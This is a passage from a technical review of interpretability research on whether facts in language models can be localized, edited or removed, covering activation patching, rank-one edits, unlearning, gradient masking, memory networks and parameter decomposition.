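Only neuron 3 normally carries the answer. Patching neurons 1 and 2, separately or together, changes nothing. Patching along $v$ involves only those two neurons but switches the output to "Paris", because it gives neuron 2 a value it never has in an ordinary run.

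Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They used Distributed Alignment Search to learn two directions that should carry the order of the two names. One was in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had not found to matter for the task, and the other was in the residual stream after that layer. They measured how much patching each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100 percent means the preference disappeared and a higher value means it reversed.

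| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, patching one direction had a much larger effect than patching the whole activation, and most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that the layer's output matrix ignores. The direction in the residual stream had neither problem. The researchers also computed what the patch would have added if the MLP had had random weights, and added that to the real layer's output. A direction learned this way reduced the preference even more than the one learned with the real weights, so its success can't have depended on what the layer had learned.

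They then patched facts in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. At the last token of the subject, they found a direction in an MLP layer that switched the answer from one city to the other when patched. The effect vanished when they removed the direction's disconnected part, and patching the layer's whole activation had a negligible effect. The learned patch therefore achieved more than the layer's own activations could. The layer may still store something about the fact, since the fact may be spread over several layers.

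Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. An MLP layer in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, so at least 4,800 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. If one component passes information to another through the residual stream past an MLP layer, that layer's neurons also receive the information, and some pattern of their activity would write the same signal to the stream. A patch to the layer can then be misleading even if the layer normally contributes nothing.

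### From a patch to a rank-one edit

The connection with ROME follows from one line of algebra. Let $u$ be the neurons' activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", and let $c$ be the difference in projection between the Colosseum prompt and the tower prompt. The patched layer then writes

$$W(u + c\,v) = Wu + c\,Wv.$$

Now leave the activations alone and change the weights to

$$W' = W + (c\,Wv)\,b^{\top}, \qquad \text{where } b^{\top}u = 1.$$

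Then $W'u = Wu + c\,Wv$, so the layer writes exactly the same vector as it does under the patch. The edit is rank-one because the added matrix is again a column times a row. Unlike a patch, the edit applies to every token of every prompt, so Makelov and colleagues chose $b$ to make $b^{\top}u$ vary as little as possible on other activations. ROME limits its side effects in the same way. Replacing the patches with these edits hardly changed the model's predictions.

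So any patch that works through a dormant direction has a matching rank-one edit. This would explain how Hase and colleagues could overwrite facts in layers where tracing had found little sign of them. But ROME searches for its new value in a different way, so its edits may not use dormant directions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these patches illusions. (Atticus Geiger is also an author of the original paper.) They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion, so the test would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves consider sound. They also attribute the observed cases to how the directions were trained and evaluated. The original paper offers some support for this. Makelov and colleagues report that the effect seems strongest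 when the search overfits a small dataset, and they fitted their factual directions to single pairs of facts.

The objection weakens the claim that such patches are a widespread problem for Distributed Alignment Search, but it doesn't affect the algebra. A patch or an edit can still change a fact through a layer that did not supply it, so both sides can agree that a changed answer alone doesn't show where the fact is stored. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for a direction in the residual stream, where information can't bypass the patch to reach later layers, and then checking which components write to that direction and which respond to it.

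### Optimized edits at random heads

Comparing an edit at the proposed location with equally good edits elsewhere avoids the dispute about which directions are natural. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) makes this comparison for truthfulness, a general tendency in a model's answers rather than a single fact. It uses Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

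They first repeated an existing method. It trains a classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, and adds to each one a vector pointing from the average false answer to the average true one. Editing these heads worked much better than editing 16 sets of random heads ($p = 1.6\times10^{-8}$), which looks like strong evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

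But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the edits. A head whose activations separate true and false answers poorly also gets a noisy vector, so its edit may fail even if a better one would have worked. Wang and Veitch therefore optimized the edits directly, training the model to prefer true answers over false ones while allowing changes only at the chosen heads. In a given layer, the edit adds

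$$(a\cdot o)\sum_{h} W_h b_h$$

to the residual stream. Here $o$ contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, $W_h$ is the output matrix of head $h$, and training finds the vectors $a$ and $b_h$. For heads outside the chosen set, $b_h$ is zero.

With optimized edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training that could change the output matrices of all heads. The random sets often did too, including those that had seemed useless before. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them were as effective as training all heads, and none of the five had scored well in the original search.

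The single-head result is less striking because the edit's strength, $a\cdot o$, depends on all 32 heads in the layer. The formula limits where the edit writes, but an edit "at one head" can still use information from the others. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model assigns to given answers instead of what it writes. These heads may therefore matter for how the model represents the truth of an answer, though Wang and Veitch don't regard this as rigorous evidence.

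They accept that a successful edit proves localization in the trivial sense that one can change the behaviour there. The strongest sense would require the location to be unique, or at least necessary. There may be useful senses in between, but they see none that would fit a location that is no better than a random one. Facts might behave differently from truthfulness, so editing five in 24 heads may not be enough to change where a model places the Eiffel Tower. Researchers could still easily apply the same control to facts by optimizing the edit at random locations of the same size.

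### Removing knowledge from a known region

Overwriting can succeed without changing the original fact, but permanently removing a fact seems to require finding it. In *unlearning*, researchers change a trained model so that it loses certain information and keeps the rest. Many unlearning methods first locate the information, then train only the weights identified in that step.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether this restriction helps. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, a tenth of which the models had to forget. Three existing localization methods each selected 10 percent of the value vectors in the MLP layers. Unlearning worked better when the researchers restricted it to randomly chosen value vectors instead.

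Poor localization could explain this result, so they made models in which they knew the right region:

1. They trained a model on the answers it was meant to keep, changing all its weights.
2. They chose a random 10 percent of the value vectors and trained only those on the answers it would later have to forget.
3. They applied unlearning either to this true region or to another random 10 percent outside it.

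For each run, they plotted how much the model had forgotten against how much it had retained and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means a better trade-off. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

| Training objective | Llama, random region | Llama, true region | OLMo, random region | OLMo, true region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent (WGA) | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
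| Preference optimization (NPO) | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| Preference optimization (DPO) | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| Randomized representations (RMU) | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

The averages never differed by more than 0.007, and no difference was close to statistical significance. With five seeds, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely. In another experiment on Llama, Lee and colleagues trained each region to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the unwanted answers. The random region did this about as well as the true one.

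An edit to one neuron can cancel the contribution of another. Suppose one neuron has a match of 2 on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and its value adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" per unit of match, for a total of 4. A second neuron in the same layer has a match of 1. If an edit makes the second neuron's value subtract 4 per unit of match, the two contributions cancel, and the layer's output is the same as if training had removed the fact. The random regions were scattered over all layers, so they probably included neurons that could do this near the ones that store the fact.

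### When the location of the removal matters

The cancellation works only when both neurons are active in the right proportion. If a multiple-choice question about the tower activates the first neuron but not the second, the model answers "Paris" again. This would not happen if training had removed the first neuron's contribution. Edits to two different regions can therefore give equal results on the original questions but differ on a new kind of question.

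Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used such questions in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They edited facts that Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B had learned in ordinary training, including which sports certain athletes play. They compared several ways of choosing the components to fine-tune. Causal tracing and related methods select components by their effect on the output. The alternative selects the *fact-lookup* layers, the MLP layers that add the sport to the athlete's vector before other components extract it.

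For the athletes, they found these layers by training classifiers to read the sport from each layer's activations and choosing the layers where accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so they first identified the components that write the answer directly to the output, and then the MLP layers that contribute most through those components. The random, tracing and fact-lookup selections contained the same number of parameters.

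When Guo and colleagues gave 16 or 64 athletes a new sport, only edits to the fact-lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions. The rate at which the model chose the new sport was more than 40 percent higher after these edits than after edits to the other selections. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63 percent of the forgotten information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the fact-lookup layers. Guo and colleagues conclude that Hase and colleagues were right about causal tracing but that other kinds of localization can help.

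This evidence has several limits. Most selections did about equally well at changing the sport of *every* basketball player. The retraining result comes from a single task, because the models relearned the facts too easily in one of the others and not at all in the CounterFact tasks. Guo and colleagues also report that classifiers could still detect the old sport in the early layers of models edited by causal tracing, but much less after fact-lookup edits. This is weaker support than it seems, because they had chosen the fact-lookup layers for the athletes according to where such classifiers succeed.

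Their result is compatible with that of Lee and colleagues, because the two experiments compare different things:

- Lee and colleagues compared two random sets of value vectors with the same role in the network. Guo and colleagues compared different stages of recall. An edit to a late component that extracts the answer leaves the sport available to any other component that reads the athlete's vector, while an edit to an earlier layer affects them all.
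- Lee and colleagues put the unwanted answers into the model by training a fixed region. Guo and colleagues worked with facts whose location nobody had chosen.
- Lee and colleagues measured the balance between forgetting and retention. Guo and colleagues also changed the format of the question and tried to bring the facts back.

Robust removal shows that the edited layers come before the paths the tests used. It does not show that these layers stored the sport, since they may only have identified the athlete. Asking the edited model about the athlete's team or place of birth would help distinguish these possibilities.

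Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, also found a benefit from precise removal. They located vectors in the weights of two language models that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them when the model ran. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attempts to extract it. But a concept covers many facts, so this doesn't show that single facts have such vectors.

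In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran a test with both a known region and an attempt at recovery. They continued training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and invented personal data. The ordinary text could change all the weights, but each of the six groups of personal data could change only its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. Half of the groups later had to be forgotten.

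They then tested how well the size or direction of each weight's change during unlearning distinguished the weights that held the unwanted data from the rest. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, a method given the locations of those weights scored 0.915. The best of three existing methods scored 0.515, although it removed the addresses from the model's answers almost as well.

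The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models on other personal data and asked for the forgotten addresses up to 200 times. The informed method leaked the fewest addresses. This fits both earlier results, that unlearning can succeed on the original questions without changing the right weights, and that changing those weights can make the removal harder to reverse. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, the best existing method resisted recovery equally well, and another existing method leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

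The informed method also used a different training objective from the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. A cleaner test would apply the same objective to the true region and to a random region of the same size, as Lee and colleagues did, and then try to recover the data from both models. Even if targeting the true region worked clearly better, the result would be about information that the experimenters had confined to chosen weights. Boglioni and colleagues note that ordinary training may not store memories so locally, and suggest that developers who train on sensitive data confine it to specific parameters from the start.

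## Networks built or decomposed so that parts can be removed separately

Developers can confine knowledge to chosen parameters by controlling which weights each training example may change. They then know where the knowledge should be, and can check whether ablating those weights removes it. Other researchers look for a way to divide an already trained network into parts that don't depend on each other.

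### Reserving weights for one subject

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an early method for confining knowledge during training. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the method directed what the model learned from 20 virology-related tokens into 80 MLP dimensions in each of the first eight layers. After these dimensions were removed and the model was retrained on virology text, the loss was still 0.182 higher on a set of biology texts related to bioweapons, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary web text.

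Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. In their main experiment, they wanted to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology, and treated three groups of articles differently:

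- *Labelled biology* (3.7 percent of the text). The model runs normally and training computes all the gradients, but then sets the gradients of the unreserved weights to zero. These articles therefore change only the reserved weights.
- *Labelled as other subjects* (a random 10 percent of the remaining articles). The reserved weights are zero while the model reads these articles, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
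- *Unlabelled* (everything else). Training proceeds as usual and can change every weight.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. This should do less incidental damage than it would in an ordinary network, because the network was also trained to run without them.

The unlabelled articles could undermine the method, because the model may learn biology from an article on medicine and store it anywhere. The gradient routing paper conjectures that this mostly won't happen, because of an effect it calls absorption. Once labelled articles have made the reserved weights useful for biology, training on unlabelled biology should tend to use and change those same weights.

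Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on short stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the other weights. Leakage was lower in larger models, although even the largest was tiny by current standards.

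The size of the gradients only partly explains the effect. Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, but the two languages changed the other weights by similar amounts. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these changes matters as well as their size.

### Removal and relearning

Shilov and colleagues converted the losses into training compute to make them easier to interpret. The table shows what fraction of the full training compute an ordinary model would need to do equally well on each subject. The alternative to masking is filtering, which leaves the unwanted articles out of the training data.

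| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masking, after the ablation | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Filtering out biology | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 4% | 33% | 115% |

(Filtering improves general knowledge because other articles take the place of the missing ones.)

The ablation removed nearly all of the model's knowledge of biology and little of its general knowledge, but it also considerably damaged its knowledge of related subjects. Some of this damage is probably a result of absorption, since the weights reserved for biology may also hold content that people would not label as biology, such as part of an article on medicine.

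A high loss could also mean that the remaining weights still contain the knowledge but the model can no longer express it. To test this, Shilov and colleagues trained the ablated model on a mixture of biology and other text and counted the steps until it matched an ordinary model on biology. It needed 350 steps, as did the model trained without biology or related subjects. The model trained without biology articles needed 325. A model that was trained normally and then made to unlearn biology with the method RMU needed only 50. The ablated model relearned biology about as slowly as models that had never seen the labelled articles, which is good evidence that the ablation removed the knowledge rather than blocking access to it.

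However, the model hadn't learned much biology even before the ablation, when it did only as well on the subject as an ordinary model with 15 percent of the training compute. In another version, Shilov and colleagues reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology articles also change the embeddings and the MLP output weights. This raised the figure to 70 percent before the ablation, but it was still 12 percent afterwards. The extra neurons may account for some of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn biology well more easily if it can use weights that it also needs for other subjects.

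*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) presents a method that builds on this work and tests it in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In an 800-million-parameter model, the method isolated four areas: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code.

### Models with different degrees of entanglement

If entanglement makes knowledge hard to remove cleanly, removal should do less collateral damage in a less entangled model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They used Selective Gradient Masking to produce models that differed in how entangled biology was with everything else. They trained six models with the same architecture and Wikipedia data as Shilov and colleagues, applying the masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the training steps. They did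 not ablate the reserved weights afterwards.

To check that this had worked, they averaged the final layer's activations over each text and measured how far the biology texts lay from the others. On three different measures, more masking increased this distance, with the largest change between 40 and 60 percent masking. The distance between related subjects and general knowledge also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much.

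They then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- *WGA* makes biology text less probable, with more weight on tokens that the model predicts confidently, while continuing to train on other text.
- *WDR* trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their starting values.
- *RMU* pushes the activations on biology text towards random directions at one layer, while holding the activations on other text in place.

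Wybitul and colleagues compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With WGA and RMU, the damage to other knowledge was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. With WDR, it was only about 1.3 times smaller, and the standard errors overlapped. The RMU results did not follow the degree of separation exactly, since the model with 20 percent masking did about as well as the most separated ones. RMU also did very little damage to other knowledge in all the models, so its fourfold difference is between two small numbers.

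The unlearning methods included no protection for related subjects such as medicine. On these subjects, WGA again did about a quarter as much damage in the separated models. WDR produced the same ordering, but the error ranges overlapped, and RMU produced no clear ordering.

The experiment is more direct than earlier ones that varied the data or the unlearning method, because it varies only the model. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may change properties of a model besides entanglement. It may affect how well the model learns biology, since heavy masking made the model of Shilov and colleagues learn it poorly. Masking also concentrates biology knowledge in the reserved weights. The unlearning methods received no information about these weights, but a method that follows gradients might change them most anyway. Only one model was trained for each amount of masking, and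 the five random seeds varied only the unlearning, so the error bars don't measure how much two models trained in the same way would differ.

The measures of separation compare activations, so we can't use them to determine which kind of entanglement made removal harmful. The subjects may have had overlapping activations, shared weights, or both.

### A memory whose contents have an address

A network with a separate place to store facts makes it easier to test whether ablation can locate single facts. Niu (2026) studied such a network in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*. (This is not the Niu who applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar.) The network learned about 40,000 invented facts, each linking one entity to another through a relation, and had to answer questions that required one fact or a chain of two.

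The network applies a block of three layers four times with the same weights. After each of the first three passes, it reads from a shared memory of 128 experts, like those in a mixture-of-experts layer. A router selects two experts for each reading. For most facts, one expert gets 93 to 98 percent of the weight in the mixture. Niu suppressed this expert and counted how many facts the network still recalled.

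| What Niu suppressed | Share of facts recalled, five networks |
| --- | --- |
| The main expert, at every step | 0.169 on average (0.020 to 0.460) |
| The main expert, at the first step only | 0.380 to 0.939 |
| A wrong expert | 1.000 on average |
| A random site | 0.988 on average |

This experiment is a positive control, a test on a case where ablation should succeed. When ablation fails to find a fact in an ordinary language model, the fact may be spread over many components, or the method may be too insensitive to find it. In Niu's network, the router separately indicates which expert supplies the fact, and ablation identifies the same expert. The wrong-expert result also shows that suppressing just any expert does not cause the loss. Niu used only facts that the network already recalled with high confidence, about 100 per network, which made a clear result more likely.

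Suppressing the main expert only at the first step understated its role because the network reads the memory again after the second and third passes. Those readings use the same weights, which the suppression had left intact, so the expert could still supply the fact. Deleting the expert's weights would have affected every reading. Similarly, silencing an MLP layer at one token position in an ordinary transformer can understate the layer's role if it supplies the same information at another position.

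### What lesions still miss in a network with a memory

Other lesions to the same networks show that ablation can mislead even when the location of the facts is known. Setting all the experts' weights to zero reduced recall from 0.998 to 0.020. Setting the router's weights to zero reduced it to 0.013, although the router has only about 0.15 percent as many parameters as the memory. The router chooses which experts to read, so without it the network can't find the facts it has stored. Judged by recall alone, the router would seem at least as likely as the experts to be where the facts are stored.

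Recall also depended on how Niu removed the memory. The network could answer almost none of the questions after Niu zeroed the experts' weights. When Niu instead blocked the memory's whole output, recall fell only to 0.33, so the rest of the network could answer about a third of the questions by itself.

Partial damage was easy to miss with simple questions. After Niu deleted a random quarter of the experts' parameters, the network still recalled 99.7 percent of single facts, but its accuracy on new two-step questions fell from 80.7 to 52.4 percent. With half of the parameters deleted, it recalled 79 percent of single facts and correctly answered 2 percent of the two-step questions. A model that still completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" may therefore have lost the ability to use that fact in multi-step reasoning.

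Niu also used two-step questions to test edits. Changing the first fact in a chain should change the answer to the whole chain. Niu compared networks with and without a memory, and with and without repeated passes, and counted only cases in which the edit had changed the answer to the simple question.

| Network | Edits that carried over to two-step questions |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary layers, no memory | 0 to 3% |
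| Repeated layers, no memory | 4 to 30% |
| Ordinary layers with memory | 71 to 96% |
| Repeated layers with memory | 78 to 92% |

In the networks without a memory, every edit changed the answer to the simple question, but few changed the answers to two-step questions that depended on it. A successful edit is thus poor evidence that the experimenter has changed the fact everywhere the network uses it. These networks may have memorized the two-step answers separately, since they had seen questions of that kind in training. If so, they have no single copy of the fact that could be edited to change every answer.

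Even in the memory, facts were not fully separate, since each expert serves about 312 of them. Changing one row of an expert's weights was enough to rewrite a fact, but it also changed the answers for 6 to 30 percent of the other facts tested in the same expert. Facts with similar activations were affected most, just as overlapping keys cause side effects in an ordinary MLP layer.

### Dividing the weights of a finished network

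These networks separate knowledge because someone designed or trained them to do so. *Adversarial parameter decomposition* instead starts from a finished network and tries to divide its weights into parts that one can remove separately. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed it mainly at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company. It writes each weight matrix as a sum

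$$W = \Delta + \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where each term $u_c v_c^{\top}$ is a *subcomponent* and $\Delta$ is a remainder that training keeps small. A subcomponent responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes in one direction, $u_c$.

The earlier two-fact matrix was a sum of this kind, with one subcomponent for "Paris" and one for "Rome". Deleting its first column damaged both facts because they share weights. If only the "Paris" subcomponent is deleted, the tower's key no longer produces any "Paris", and the Colosseum's key produces exactly one unit of "Rome".

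The difficulty is that a matrix can be written as such a sum in countless ways, most of which tell us nothing about how the network works. The method therefore looks for a division in which any given input needs only a few subcomponents. A second network predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token. Leaving the remainder aside, the experimenter can then replace the matrix with

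$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1,$$

and the model's predictions should stay the same for *every* permitted choice of the numbers $m_c$. If a subcomponent has an importance of 1, it has to stay. If it has an importance of 0, one should be able to keep it, remove it or remove part of it, regardless of what one does with the other unimportant subcomponents.

### Why any combination has to work

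This requirement addresses the problem of joint computation. Suppose one subcomponent adds 4 to the logit of "Paris" and another subtracts 4. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts together would wrongly pass them. They fail the stricter requirement because removing only one of them changes the answer.

The requirement also keeps backups from being missed. If either of two subcomponents is enough to produce "Paris", removing one at a time makes both look unimportant. But they can't both have an importance of 0, because it would then have to be possible to remove both together without losing "Paris". In the earlier formula for joint ablations, the single effects of unimportant subcomponents and all interactions among them must be close to zero.

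The method shows that the remaining subcomponents are necessary for the model's output on that input, but not what each one contributes. If A and B are both necessary to produce "Paris", both will have an importance of 1, whether A stores the city and B moves it or they compute it jointly. If two subcomponents are equally good backups for each other, the method may also have to assign importance to one of them arbitrarily.

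Testing every combination is impossible with thousands of subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore test random combinations and also search for harmful ones by adjusting the numbers $m_c$ step by step to make the predictions as wrong as possible. The method is called "adversarial" because of this search.

### Results on a small language model

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained in the ordinary way. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important at any one token. Many responded to recognizable kinds of text, such as the first characters of emoticons. In the attention layers, most subcomponents were spread over several heads. Removing one of them greatly reduced attention to recent tokens across a whole layer, an effect that deleting a single head could not have produced.

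Removing random amounts of the unimportant subcomponents raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 about 27 percent of the way through its training, so this increase is larger than it looks. Keeping only the important subcomponents gave a loss of about 2.9 to 3.0.

The decomposition did not withstand a determined search for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents to remove. The divergence from the original predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, so some of these subcomponents do matter when removed in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues want to make the decomposition more robust, but argue that complete robustness may be too much to ask, since a strong enough search could exploit accidental interference between parts the model isn't using. They don't have a satisfying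 answer to how much robustness is enough.

An example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows how a weaker test can mislead. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They looked for a small set of subcomponents that could produce this word, first without the search for harmful combinations and then with it.

| Subcomponents kept | Probability with only these | With random amounts of the others | With harmful amounts of the others |
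| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female, and the other two detect the verb and indicate that a pronoun is likely to follow. Alone, the six do better than the whole model, but they can't suppress other subcomponents that favour different words, which the model also has to do to reach its answer. A set of parts that is enough to produce an answer can therefore be much smaller than the set that determines the answer in the full network. Even the larger set is incomplete, since harmful combinations reduced the probability from 0.586 to 0.443.

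They also edited one subcomponent by hand to make the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but they had chosen a task with unusually specialized subcomponents, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave the same result with fewer side effects. None of the main examples concerns a fact such as the location of a tower, so it is unclear whether the method can isolate one.

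All of these results come from the developers. Other work had applied an earlier version of the method to a single layer of GPT-2 small, but Bushnaq and colleagues say that work didn't measure robustness to harmful combinations. They have released their code, so others can repeat the decomposition and test it with a stronger search.

### What engineered separation says about ordinary training

Separating facts in an engineered network doesn't show that they are separable in an ordinary one. Selective Gradient Masking encourages separation in a way that ordinary training doesn't, and the model trained without it was the most entangled of the six that Wybitul and colleagues compared. Niu's networks without a memory also learned facts, but edits to them rarely carried over to related questions. A network can therefore learn a fact without storing it in a part that can be changed or removed separately.

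The engineered networks are more useful as a standard of comparison. If the weights removed from an ordinary model held most of its knowledge of biology, the model should relearn biology about as slowly as one that never saw the subject. If it recovers in a seventh of the time, as the model treated with RMU did, much of the knowledge was probably still there. Niu's router shows that removing the route to stored knowledge can look the same as removing the knowledge, so experimenters need further tests like this even after a large, selective loss of performance.
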